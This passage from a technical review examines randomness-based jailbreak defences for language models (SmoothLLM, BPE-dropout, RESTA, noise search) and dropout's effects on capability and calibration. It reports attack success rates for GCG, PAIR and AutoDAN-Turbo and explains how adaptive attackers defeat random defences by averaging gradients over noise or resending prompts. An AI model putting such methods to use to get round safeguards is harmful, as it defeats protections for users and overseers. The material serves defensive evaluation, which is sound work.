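$$1-\sum_{j<N/2}\binom{N}{j}\,a^j(1-a)^{N-j}.$$

The attack prompts for Llama-2 averaged 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. Swapping 10% of the characters changes 16, about nine of them in the suffix. If changing eight suffix characters is enough to stop the attack ($k=8$), a single altered copy stops it about 79% of the time, and a vote over ten copies stops it 99.3% of the time. Unlike the certificates from randomized smoothing, this calculation holds only for attacks that are that fragile.

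### How well SmoothLLM works

With two copies of the prompt and 10% of the characters in each swapped, GCG's success rate fell from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna-13B and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama-2-7B. With more than six copies, it fell below 1% on both. Neither model had been trained on noisy prompts. A vote alone can therefore reach rates similar to Cheng and colleagues' 1.2% against GCG, so their result isn't evidence that noise in training helped.

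Robey and colleagues also compared SmoothLLM with a perplexity filter, which rejects any prompt that a language model finds too improbable. SmoothLLM used ten copies and changed 5% of the characters. These are attack success rates in percent:

| Attack and model | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Vicuna-13B | 58 | 1 | 1 |
| GCG, GPT-3.5 | 34 | 1 | 1 |
| PAIR, Vicuna-13B | 82 | 81 | 47 |
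| PAIR, GPT-3.5 | 76 | 15 | 12 |
| PAIR, GPT-4 | 50 | 43 | 25 |

The filter contains no randomness, yet it stopped GCG as well as SmoothLLM did. GCG's suffixes are easy to disrupt and spot, so success against them is weak evidence for any defence. SmoothLLM did better than the filter against PAIR, whose prompts are fluent, but nearly half of PAIR's attacks on Vicuna still worked against SmoothLLM.

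The way Robey and colleagues scored some of their results both understates and overstates how well the defence works. In the main GCG experiments, they counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a jailbreak. When the noise was heavy, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, which this rule could count as a successful attack. Some of their headline figures also come from whichever combination of $N$ and $q$ worked best, which makes the defence look better than it would at a setting chosen in advance.

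The noise also makes the model less accurate on ordinary prompts. On PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, patches covering 5% of the characters lowered Llama-2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%, even with 20 copies. Swapping the same share of characters lowered it to 64.3%. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions with four options, swapping lowered accuracy from 33.8% to 24.8%, which is no better than guessing.

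Robey and colleagues propose a variant that avoids most of this loss of performance. It treats a prompt as a jailbreak only if every copy produces a harmful answer, and otherwise returns the model's answer to the original prompt. They report that this restored ordinary performance on a test of instruction-following and let through none of the GCG attacks on Vicuna. But the rule as written should fail against GCG, because if noise breaks the suffix in even one copy, the system returns the jailbroken answer to the original prompt. The description may omit a step, since the reported result is hard to explain without one.

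### Random tokenisation

BPE-dropout randomly changes how a prompt is split into tokens without changing its text. Despite its name, it doesn't switch off units in the network. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges common pairs into longer tokens. BPE-dropout skips each merge with some probability, so "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". This could disrupt an attack that depends on an exact sequence of tokens, while the model should still understand an ordinary request that is split differently.

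Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested this against GCG on three 7-billion-parameter chat models. Of the several rates they tried, 0.4 worked best for Vicuna and Guanaco. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests with which each model complied, with and without the attack suffix.

| Model | With suffix, normal tokens | With suffix, rate 0.4 | Without suffix, normal tokens | Without suffix, rate 0.4 |
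|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79 | 52 | 6 | 11 |
| Guanaco | 95 | 52 | 31 | 33 |
| Falcon | 70 | 78 | 78 | 73 |

The defence weakened the attack on Vicuna and Guanaco, but about half the attempts still worked. Jain and colleagues describe the attack's success rate on Falcon as unchanged, although their table shows a rise of 8 points. Falcon complied with most of the harmful requests even without an attack, so the defence had few refusals to restore.

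Random tokenisation also made Vicuna and Guanaco slightly more likely to answer harmful requests that had no suffix. This fits Shahani and Scheutz's finding that noise in the activations can weaken refusals. Training a model to refuse normally tokenised requests may not teach it to refuse the same requests when they are split into smaller pieces. The defence also reduced the quality of ordinary answers. The AlpacaEval win rate fell from 54.4% to 47.6% for Vicuna and from 53.2% to 48.9% for Guanaco.

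Jain and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning with BPE-dropout could teach a model to refuse fragmented requests as reliably as normal ones. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning two copies of a model on the same refusals, one with BPE-dropout and one without, then attacking both with BPE-dropout on and off. Comparing the copies with it on would show whether the training makes refusals of fragmented requests more reliable, and repeating the comparison with it off would show whether the training also protects a model that uses normal tokenisation.

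### Noise on the embeddings, with a vote on every token

Noise added to embeddings can be adjusted more finely than typing errors, which damage words in ways that are hard to control. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) proposed RESTA, which makes ten copies of the prompt's embeddings and adds different noise to each. It adds noise only to the user's text, leaving the developer's instructions and chat formatting unchanged.

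Unlike SmoothLLM, which votes on complete answers, RESTA votes on each token. The model predicts the next token from each of ten noisy copies of the prompt, and the system adds the most common prediction to the answer and to every copy before the next vote. Voting stops after 20 tokens, and the model finishes the answer from the clean prompt and those tokens. Stopping early saves computation, and it works because an answer that opens with a refusal usually remains a refusal. RESTA also needs no judge to label the answers.

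Hase and colleagues tried several kinds of noise. Ordinary Gaussian noise moves an embedding $e$ in a random direction. What they call hard directional noise only stretches or shrinks it:

$$e' = e + z\,\frac{e}{\lVert e\rVert},$$

where $z$ is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$. They expected this to preserve more meaning, on the theory that meaning lies mostly in a vector's direction.

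Hard directional noise disrupted the attacks with smaller changes to the embeddings than Gaussian noise did, although its $\sigma$ was larger. Over similar ranges of attack success, $\sigma$ was 0.2 to 1.2 for hard directional noise and 0.01 to 0.04 for Gaussian noise. The typical length of hard directional noise is about $\sigma$, but Gaussian noise disturbs all 5,120 numbers in a Vicuna-13B embedding, so its length is about $\sigma\sqrt{5120}$, or 0.7 to 2.9.

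The table gives attack success rates in percent. Hase and colleagues' ablation combines RESTA's token-by-token vote with SmoothLLM's changes to characters.

| Attack and model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Changed characters, token vote | RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Vicuna-13B | 94 | 7 | 44 | 2 |
| PAIR, Vicuna-13B | 84.1 | 65.8 | 63.4 | 30.4 |
| Random search, Vicuna-13B | 96 | 68 | 73 | 44 |
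| Random search, Llama-2-7B | 69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The random-search attack combines a handwritten template with a suffix that it improves by trial and error. How well noise defends against it depends on the model. The attack still succeeded 44% of the time on Vicuna despite the noise, while very little noise stopped it completely on Llama-2.

RESTA kept more of Vicuna's usefulness than SmoothLLM did. Vicuna scored 61.5% on AlpacaEval without a defence, 50.3% with RESTA at the noise strength used against GCG and PAIR in the table, and 27.8% with SmoothLLM at its default setting of ten copies and 10% of characters swapped. RESTA's advantage was much smaller on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow precise instructions. Vicuna scored 47% there without a defence, 27.5% with RESTA and 24% with SmoothLLM. Reducing RESTA's noise to $\sigma=0.4$ raised the IFEval score to 44.4%, but PAIR then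 succeeded half the time.

The ablation suggests that much of RESTA's advantage comes from adding noise to embeddings. With $\sigma=0.8$, RESTA let through 9% of GCG attacks and scored 57.7% on AlpacaEval. The version that changed characters instead let through 44% and scored 47.5%.

The comparison with SmoothLLM is less even, because Hase and colleagues varied their noise by attack and model while SmoothLLM ran at its defaults. They used hard directional noise against GCG and PAIR, a softer version against random search on Vicuna, and noise at right angles to the embeddings on Llama-2. A real defender has to choose one setting before knowing which attack they will face.

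### Searching for noise that brings back a refusal

SmoothLLM and RESTA draw their noise once for each copy and take a vote. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, a preprint from May 2026, describes a method that instead searches for noise that makes the model refuse. If the method finds any, it classifies the prompt as a jailbreak and blocks it.

Attackers usually start with a request that the model refuses and revise it many times until one version succeeds. Successful prompts should therefore be rare and surrounded by similar prompts that fail, so a little randomness should bring back the refusal. A harmless prompt hasn't been revised in this way, so adding randomness should produce another ordinary answer or, if there is too much, gibberish.

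In the experiments, the strength of the noise had no simple relation to the chance of a refusal. Refusals and compliant answers alternated as the strength increased, which is why the method has to search. Disturbing the last token of the prompt worked better than disturbing harmful words, and changing one number in that token's embedding worked as well as changing 20. Noise in deeper layers rarely produced a refusal.

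Successful disturbances also tended to move an embedding towards a few particular tokens. For Llama-2 and Vicuna, three tokens accounted for about 90% of successes. The method first tries four steps towards each of these tokens, then draws strengths at random. Within 50 attempts, it detected about 90% of jailbreaks.

A search needs only one success, whereas a vote needs a majority. If each attempt independently produces a refusal with probability $r$, the chance of at least one refusal in $B$ attempts is

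$$1-(1-r)^B .$$

With 50 attempts, $r$ needs to be only about 4.5% to detect 90% of jailbreaks, but it must be below about 0.02% on harmless prompts to keep false alarms below 1%. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which they are not, but it shows why a longer search catches more jailbreaks and also risks more false alarms.

These are the detection rates on jailbreaks that had succeeded against each undefended model, in percent:

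| Model | GCG | PAIR | Random search | Few-shot attack | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 99 | 100 | 88 | 100 | 65 |
| Llama-2-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 87 | 98 | 99 | 52 |

The few-shot attack fills the prompt with special formatting tokens and examples of compliance. AutoDAN-Turbo, the strongest attack in the test, uses a language model to develop and combine jailbreak strategies. It escaped detection a third to a half of the time.

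False alarms were at most 1% on AlpacaEval and 2% on IFEval, but these are collections of ordinary instructions, most of which give a model no reason to refuse. A harmless question about poisons or lock-picking is a harder test because the model may already be close to refusing it. Chen and colleagues' measurements of refusals on borderline requests would better indicate how often such a detector interrupts legitimate users.

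The preprint also tests the defence on closed models. The defence finds disturbances on an open model, converts them into words and sends the altered prompt to the closed model. Trying many alterations per prompt detected 71% of PAIR attacks on GPT-4.1 and 83% on Gemini-2.5. With one alteration, the rates were 33% and 27%. The results for closed models do not include false-alarm rates, which matter more when the defence tries many alterations.

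### Why randomness can look stronger than it is

Randomness can make an attack fail without making the model more reliable. An attacker who has the weights usually follows the gradient of the loss. If the defence draws new noise for every query, the gradient changes each time, and a single draw may point the attack in a poor direction. This is a form of gradient masking, the same weakness as in the image defences that Ford and colleagues re-examined.

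Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how to overcome it. The attacker targets the average loss over the defence's random choices $t$. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so it can be estimated from $k$ draws:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x)))\big]\approx\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(f(t_j(x))) .$$

Write $G$ for the true average gradient, and suppose that each draw adds a random part of length $r$. In high dimensions the random parts are nearly at right angles to $G$ and to each other. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and $G$, which is 1 when they point the same way, is therefore about

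$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2/(k\lVert G\rVert^2)}} .$$

If the random part is three times as long as $G$, one draw gives a cosine of 0.32, ten draws give 0.73 and a hundred give 0.96.

Athalye and colleagues attacked, among other defences, SAP, the dropout-like image defence that *Defensive Dropout* used for comparison. SAP switches off units at random while the network classifies an image. Its designers had tested it with one gradient step computed from one random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at every step and fixed a numerical problem in the gradients. Their attack reduced the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% within a standard limit on the attack's size.

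Athalye and colleagues also broke a defence that resized and padded each image at random. They averaged over samples of the random choices, which cut accuracy from 32.8% to zero, although the defence's designers had said that attacking all the choices together was computationally impossible. Of the nine defences they examined from one 2018 conference, seven relied on gradients being unusable in some way. They broke six of these completely and one partly.

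Later research on image defences adopted these checks. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) describes them as a requirement for new defences based on randomness. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) warns that passing a standard list of checks is not enough to show that a defence works.

Averaging over random draws takes more computation for text than for images. GCG compares 512 candidate suffixes at each step, and testing each on ten random draws would raise the total from about 256,000 queries to 2.56 million. Jain and colleagues argue that this added computation is a benefit, because attacks on language models already need far more of it than attacks on images, so they would judge a text defence partly by how much it adds. Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on an attacker's computing power, and say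 that making an attack ten times slower does not make a model more robust. Each position is reasonable for a different threat. A tenfold increase in computation may deter a casual user, but it will not stop a well-funded attacker who can reuse a successful prompt.

Randomness also gives an attacker a new chance with every attempt. In the SmoothLLM example above, ten copies stopped the attack 99.3% of the time. If the attacker sends the same prompt 100 times and the system draws new noise each time, the chance of at least one success is about 52%. Developers could reduce this risk by limiting repeated requests or fixing the noise for each prompt, although fixed noise gives the attacker a stable target.

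### What happened in adaptive tests

Most of the low success rates above come from prompts that attackers had developed against an undefended model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and related attacks. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although the original evaluations of most had found success rates near zero.

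Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM against an adaptive version of GCG. Because nobody can compute a gradient through random character changes and a vote, they attacked an approximation that averages over tokens, then tried the resulting suffixes on the real system. These suffixes were no stronger than ordinary GCG suffixes. This could mean that SmoothLLM is hard to attack, or that the approximation was a poor substitute.

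Jain and colleagues tested BPE-dropout against a suffix made of single characters separated by spaces, which leaves the tokenizer almost nothing to split. At a dropout rate of 0.4, the spaced suffix succeeded 11% of the time on Vicuna, the same as no suffix, while the original suffix succeeded 52% of the time. On Guanaco, the spaced suffix succeeded 50% of the time and the original 52%. They optimised the spaced suffix with BPE-dropout off, so they did not test an attacker who averages over random tokenisations.

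Hase and colleagues tested RESTA only with stored attack prompts, not adaptive attacks. The preprint on searching for noise later reported adaptive tests of RESTA, SmoothLLM and its own method, with PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo run directly against each defended model. The figures are attack success rates in percent, first for ordinary attacks and then for adaptive ones.

| Defence | Vicuna-13B, PAIR | Vicuna-13B, AutoDAN-Turbo | Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR | Qwen2.5-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo |
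|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 75 | 31 | 60 |
| SmoothLLM | 55 → 63 | 52 → 52 | 25 → 29 | 53 → 49 |
| RESTA | 30 → 36 | 44 → 48 | 22 → 24 | 49 → 46 |
| Search for noise | 0 → 2 | 26 → 33 | 4 → 4 | 29 → 30 |

SmoothLLM gave Vicuna little protection against adaptive PAIR, which succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 69% without a defence. RESTA roughly halved the attack's success rate. Searching for noise worked best in every column, though adaptive AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded against it about a third of the time.

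These adaptive attacks were probably not the strongest available. On Qwen, AutoDAN-Turbo did slightly worse when it adapted, at 49% instead of 53% against SmoothLLM and 46% instead of 49% against RESTA. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the ordinary prompts, so a full adaptive attack should do worse only by chance. Athalye and colleagues recommend running many attacks and counting the best one for each input, which would remove this problem. PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo also rewrite prompts instead of following gradients, so the table does not show what an attacker could achieve by averaging gradients over the noise.

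## Costs and benefits for capability and calibration

Even weak protection would be worth having if dropout did not make the model worse in other ways. Its effect on performance depends largely on how often training repeats the same data. Dropout made small language models worse when they were trained on each text once, but it often helps a model that trains repeatedly on a small dataset. It can also make a model's confidence more accurate, although a simpler correction often works equally well. None of these benefits is evidence that a model resists attack.

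### Dropout in pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection. BERT, GPT-2 and other well-known models of their generation used a dropout rate of 0.1 at this stage. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested whether dropout still helps when a model makes only one pass through its data, as large models usually do.

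Researchers pretrained BERT with dropout rates of 0 and 0.1. They also pretrained the 160-million-parameter and 1.4-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, an open family of models that generate text from left to right, with rates of 0 and 0.3. Some Pythia runs used "early dropout", which switches dropout off after the first 35% of training.

The models trained without dropout had a lower loss on held-out text than those trained with it. The Pythia models without dropout also did better on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability. After fine-tuning, the BERT model trained without dropout scored higher on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, and marginally higher on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Early dropout was also worse than no dropout. On the larger Pythia model, a dropout rate of 0.15 reduced performance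 less than a rate of 0.3, averaged over three seeds.

Liu and colleagues plot these scores without tabulating them, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The amount of training is also unclear, because they report about 1.1 billion tokens for Pythia, but their step count and batch sizes imply about 12 billion for the larger model and 98 billion for the smaller one. Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens, far more than any of these figures, so the result may not carry over exactly to large models.

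Liu and colleagues say that developers no longer use dropout to pretrain large models, and note that the report on Meta's original LLaMA models does not mention it. That omission does not prove that the dropout rate was zero. Their paper dates from May 2025, so it does not cover what developers have done since. It also leaves open whether developers use dropout in fine-tuning, where they more often repeat data. Liu and colleagues used dropout when they fine-tuned BERT, regardless of the rate they had used in pretraining.

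Dropout also made facts harder to edit with one method. Liu and colleagues tried to replace facts stored in BERT using MEND, which turns fine-tuning gradients into targeted changes to the weights. These edits succeeded more often in the model pretrained without dropout, though a second method worked equally well on both models. They suggest that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact, but they did not test how this affects the removal of refusals or dangerous knowledge. If refusals were also stored in several copies, they might be harder to remove through harmful fine-tuning, but developers would also have more trouble removing dangerous knowledge.

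### Why repeated data change the answer

Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the average loss on new text for a model with weights $\theta$ and dropout off, and let $R(\theta)$ be the amount by which dropout raises that loss. In a single pass, every text is new, so each training step follows the slope of $\ell$ on average. With dropout on, it follows the slope of

$$\ell(\theta)+R(\theta),$$

which generally has its minimum somewhere else. Dropout therefore pulls the model away from the weights that would predict new text best, and its randomness makes each step noisier.

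When training data repeat, a model can lower its loss by memorising details that don't help with new text. A memorised detail that depends on a few units fails whenever dropout removes one of them. Dropout can therefore reduce overfitting that would not have occurred in a single pass through the data.

*One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) suggests starting the dropout rate at zero for the first pass over the data and raising it with each repetition. *No Train No Gain* (2023) also links dropout's usefulness to repeated data, and notes that even the largest models of the time were trained for less than one full pass.

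That may change as high-quality text runs short. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists carefully tuned dropout among the remedies for the memorisation caused by repeating training data. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) found that repeating a small collection of mathematical text improved accuracy up to a point and then caused overfitting. The damage was uneven across tokens, and the paper treats this as a reason to regularise some tokens more than others, which a uniform dropout rate cannot do.

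### How to measure calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weights each gap by the number of answers $n_b$ in that bin:

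$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\big| .$$

Suppose that a model gives 60 answers with a confidence of 0.90 and gets 75% of them right, and 40 answers with a confidence of 0.60 and gets 55% right. Then

$$\mathrm{ECE}=0.6\times0.15+0.4\times0.05=0.11 .$$

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence does not show which answers to trust. This model got 67 of its 100 answers right, so its ECE would have been zero if it had reported 67% confidence every time. Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025) give a similar warning in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*. Tao (2025) compared 80 models in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* and found that good calibration did not necessarily help to separate right answers from wrong ones, and that high accuracy did not guarantee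 reliable confidence.

### Dropout in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can improve a model's accuracy while making its confidence much less reliable. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) give an example from Winogrande, a commonsense test with two options per question. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning raised accuracy from 51.1% to 76.0%, but it also raised the average loss from 1.656 to 2.614. Always giving each option a 50% chance would produce a loss of only 0.693. If nearly all of the fine-tuned model's loss came from its wrong answers, it typically gave the right option a chance of about 1 in 50,000 on those questions.

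*LoRA Dropout as a Sparsity Regularizer for Overfitting Control* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tries to limit this kind of overfitting by randomly removing rows and columns from the two small matrices that LoRA trains. An entry in the product of the matrices is kept only if both its row and its column are kept, so a dropout rate of $p$ removes a share $2p-p^2$ of the entries. The method averages the training loss over several random masks, and at test time it leaves dropout on and averages the model's outputs.

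They tested it on DeBERTaV3-base with LoRA and with AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the size of the matrices. The table gives percentages without their method, then with it.

| Fine-tuning and task | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, film reviews (SST-2) | 3.61 → 3.07 | 94.95 → 95.87 |
| LoRA, entailment (RTE) | 14.45 → 9.88 | 85.20 → 88.09 |
| LoRA, paraphrase (MRPC) | 11.00 → 8.56 | 89.95 → 91.42 |
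| AdaLoRA, film reviews | 3.09 → 2.59 | 96.10 → 96.22 |
| AdaLoRA, entailment | 12.12 → 11.15 | 88.09 → 88.81 |
| AdaLoRA, paraphrase | 8.62 → 5.07 | 90.69 → 91.18 |

Calibration improved in every row, but part of the gain may reflect better accuracy. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so a rise in accuracy at the same average confidence lowers the ECE by the same amount. Higher accuracy could account for 2.9 of the 4.6 points on entailment with LoRA. It could account for only 0.5 of the 3.6 points on paraphrase with AdaLoRA, so the confidence itself probably improved there.

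The method also slightly improved a larger model's general knowledge. LLaMA-2-7B scored 40.79% on MMLU before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on a cleaned version of Alpaca, it scored 40.61% with ordinary LoRA and 42.47% with the dropout method. However, the score on science and technology questions fell from 34.40% to 34.07%.

Lin and colleagues separated the effect of dropout in training from that of averaging at test time, but only for task scores. On paraphrase and grammatical acceptability, using both worked best. Using dropout only at test time was worse than not using it at all, perhaps because the model had never been trained with parts of its matrices missing. They did not make the same comparison for ECE, so it is unclear which part improved calibration.

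### Averaging over dropout masks

Leaving dropout on while a model answers and averaging the results is called Monte Carlo dropout. With $T$ random masks $m_1,\dots,m_T$, the averaged probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

$$\bar p(y\mid x)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p(y\mid x,m_t).$$

Averaging lowers confidence when the passes disagree. If one pass gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 and another gives "no" 0.75, their average confidence is 0.85, but the averaged probability of "yes" is only 0.60. In general,

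$$\max_y \bar p(y\mid x)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_y p(y\mid x,m_t),$$

so the averaged answer is never more confident than the individual passes are on average. This helps an overconfident model, harms an underconfident one, and does almost nothing when the passes agree.

Kamsteeg and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to decide whether two database records described the same thing. After training, they switched dropout on in one layer near the output and averaged ten passes. For company records, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.0552 to 0.0543. For product listings, it stayed at 0.0193, and the classification score fell slightly. Across six datasets, the changes in ECE were almost never statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the passes were too similar because the dropout layer received the same input from the rest of the network each time.

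Temperature scaling did better, lowering ECE to 0.0424 for companies and 0.0147 for products. This method divides the model's raw scores $z_i$ by a single number $\tau$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}} .$$

A value of $\tau$ above 1 lowers the model's confidence. The developer chooses $\tau$ using labelled examples, and the model then needs only one pass per question.

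Samplawski and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with newer models. On OpenBookQA, with Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, temperature scaling was competitive with two more elaborate methods of estimating uncertainty. In a separate test on Winogrande, they included Monte Carlo dropout, training LoRA with a dropout rate of 0.1 and averaging ten passes. Monte Carlo dropout and the other uncertainty methods improved calibration most when the training set was small. As it grew, the results of all the methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, converged. For someone who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier, they recommend collecting labelled examples and using temperature scaling.

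*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) also found Monte Carlo dropout worse calibrated than its own method. On reasoning with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Monte Carlo dropout had an ECE of 11.9% and the paper's method 5.81%, with similar accuracy (50.0% and 51.1%). Neither this comparison nor Samplawski's shows how dropout in training affects calibration when the model answers in a single pass. Testing that would require fine-tuning one model with dropout and another without, then measuring the ECE of each with dropout off.

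### Using disagreement as a measure of confidence

Besides being averaged, random passes can be used to measure disagreement. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) had five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters solve maths problems with dropout off. They then kept each written solution fixed, switched dropout on, and recorded how the probabilities for the final answer's tokens varied. This did not affect accuracy, because the answers stayed the same.

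Their score for each answer token is

$$H(\bar p)-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t),$$

where $p_t$ is the list of token probabilities from pass $t$, $\bar p$ is the average of these lists, and $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. If half the passes are certain of one token and half are certain of another, the score is high. If every pass gives both tokens a 50% chance, the score is zero, because the passes agree that they are unsure. The score therefore measures only the uncertainty that dropout reveals. A fixed formula converts it into a confidence.

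The method did best on GSMHard, a set of difficult arithmetic problems. The table compares the method's expected calibration error (ECE) with that of the average probability of the answer's tokens, before and after isotonic regression, which uses labelled examples to map each confidence level to the accuracy observed at that level.

| Model | Accuracy | Token probability | Disagreement under dropout | Token probability, corrected |
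|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.0% | 0.622 | 0.152 | 0.064 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.8% | 0.725 | 0.078 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 32.0% | 0.637 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 81.0% | 0.190 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 70.1% | 0.298 | 0.188 | 0.077 |

Dropout greatly reduced the error, but the simple correction reduced it more on four of the five models. On two easier datasets, averaging token probabilities over the whole written solution usually gave a lower ECE than disagreement under dropout and required no extra forward passes.

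Ma and colleagues also had to choose a separate dropout rate for each model and dataset, which makes the method less practical when the developer does not know what users will ask. They needed about five passes for a stable score. The repeated passes take longer, but they avoid the accuracy lost by voting over altered prompts.

### Noise against hallucinations

*Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) uses noise to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Its method, NoiseFiT, adds Gaussian noise to the activations of selected layers during LoRA fine-tuning.

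NoiseFiT selects which layers to perturb by their signal-to-noise ratio. It runs the model with and without noise, then divides the average size of each layer's clean activations by the average change that the noise causes. Some runs perturb the layers with the highest ratios, and others perturb those with the lowest. Khadangi and colleagues perturbed 3 layers in most models, and 3, 6, 12 or all layers in Mistral-7B.

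The standard deviation of the noise also changes during training:

$$\sigma_{\mathrm{eff}}=\sigma\,\alpha\,g\;\mathrm{MAD}(h)\;w(h)\;e^{\bar H}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the base level, $\alpha$ is a learned multiplier, and $g$ is a setting between 0 and 1. $\mathrm{MAD}(h)$ measures the typical spread of the activations $h$, and $w(h)$ reduces the noise for activations far from their median. $\bar H$ is the average entropy of the model's predictions, so the noise grows as the predictions become more uncertain.

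The training loss combines three terms: the usual prediction loss without noise, a penalty for differences between the noisy output and a temperature-scaled version of the clean output, and a penalty for differences between two noisy outputs. Because $\alpha$, which controls the size of the noise, is learned, training could lower the last term by shrinking the noise. The baseline is fine-tuned on the prediction loss alone, without noise, so any difference in results could come from either the noise or the extra terms.

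Khadangi and colleagues used xAI's Grok 3 both to write 832 training examples and to judge answers to 208 test prompts. On Mistral-7B, the score for questions about the causes of disease rose from 93.3% to 100%, and the score for scientific discoveries rose from 81.2% to 88.2%. Scores for animals and for the subjects of paintings fell below the base model's. The 208 prompts cover 17 categories, or about 12 prompts each, so in a typical category a single prompt changes the score by about 8 points, which is more than either gain.

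Results on standard benchmarks were mixed. For each model, the table compares the baseline's score with the range of scores across all the noisy runs. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, baseline | MMLU-Pro, with noise | IFEval, baseline | IFEval, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.86 | 11.67–12.28 | 8.69 | 6.47–7.95 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.81 | 25.27–25.85 | 9.98 | 8.87–10.91 |
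| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17.43 | 18.29–18.75 | 15.16 | 12.20–14.60 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 14.92 | 13.63–14.85 | 37.52 | 29.21–39.37 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.01 | 29.00–30.28 | 11.46 | 10.17–14.42 |

Every noisy run of the smallest Llama and of Qwen followed instructions less well than the baseline, and every noisy run of Gemma scored lower on MMLU-Pro. In one Gemma run, noise with $\sigma=0.1$ also cut the maths score from 4.74 to 2.15.

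Khadangi and colleagues emphasise the best setting for each test, which makes the method look more reliable than it is. For Mistral, they compared 20 noisy runs with one baseline run. On MMLU-Pro, three of the 20 beat the baseline, one tied and 16 did worse. The IFEval results are more encouraging, with 17 beating the baseline, but if that single baseline run happened to score low, most of the noisy runs would look good. Several baseline runs with different seeds would show whether the gain is real.

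### Why good calibration does not imply resistance to attack

Most experiments on dropout and noise measure only one or two of robustness, capability and calibration. Yang and colleagues came closer to measuring all three when they tested label smoothing, but their confidence figures were not enough to show whether the models were well calibrated.

Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen3 model that reads images to answer questions about medical scans, then measured its accuracy and uncertainty after adding Gaussian noise to the scans. Accuracy fell sharply with every method they tested. Ordinary fine-tuning left the model confident in its wrong answers, while several uncertainty methods and temperature scaling reduced that confidence. Lower confidence is useful when a scanner produces a poor image, but the study used random noise rather than an adversarial attack.

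Temperature scaling is the clearest example of improving calibration without improving robustness. It divides all the scores by the same positive number, so the highest score stays the highest. An attacker's text that makes a classifier choose the wrong label before scaling will still do so afterwards, so the attack success rate stays the same even if the expected calibration error (ECE) falls by half.

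ECE is also an average over ordinary questions, whereas an attacker looks for rare failures. Suppose a certain kind of prompt makes up a share $q$ of ordinary use. If the model's answers to those prompts changed from right to wrong at the same confidence, ECE would change by at most $q$. For a prompt that occurs once in a million questions, that is 0.000001, which is too small to notice, but an attacker can send that prompt every time. The strings that GCG finds are even rarer, because ordinary users would almost never type them.

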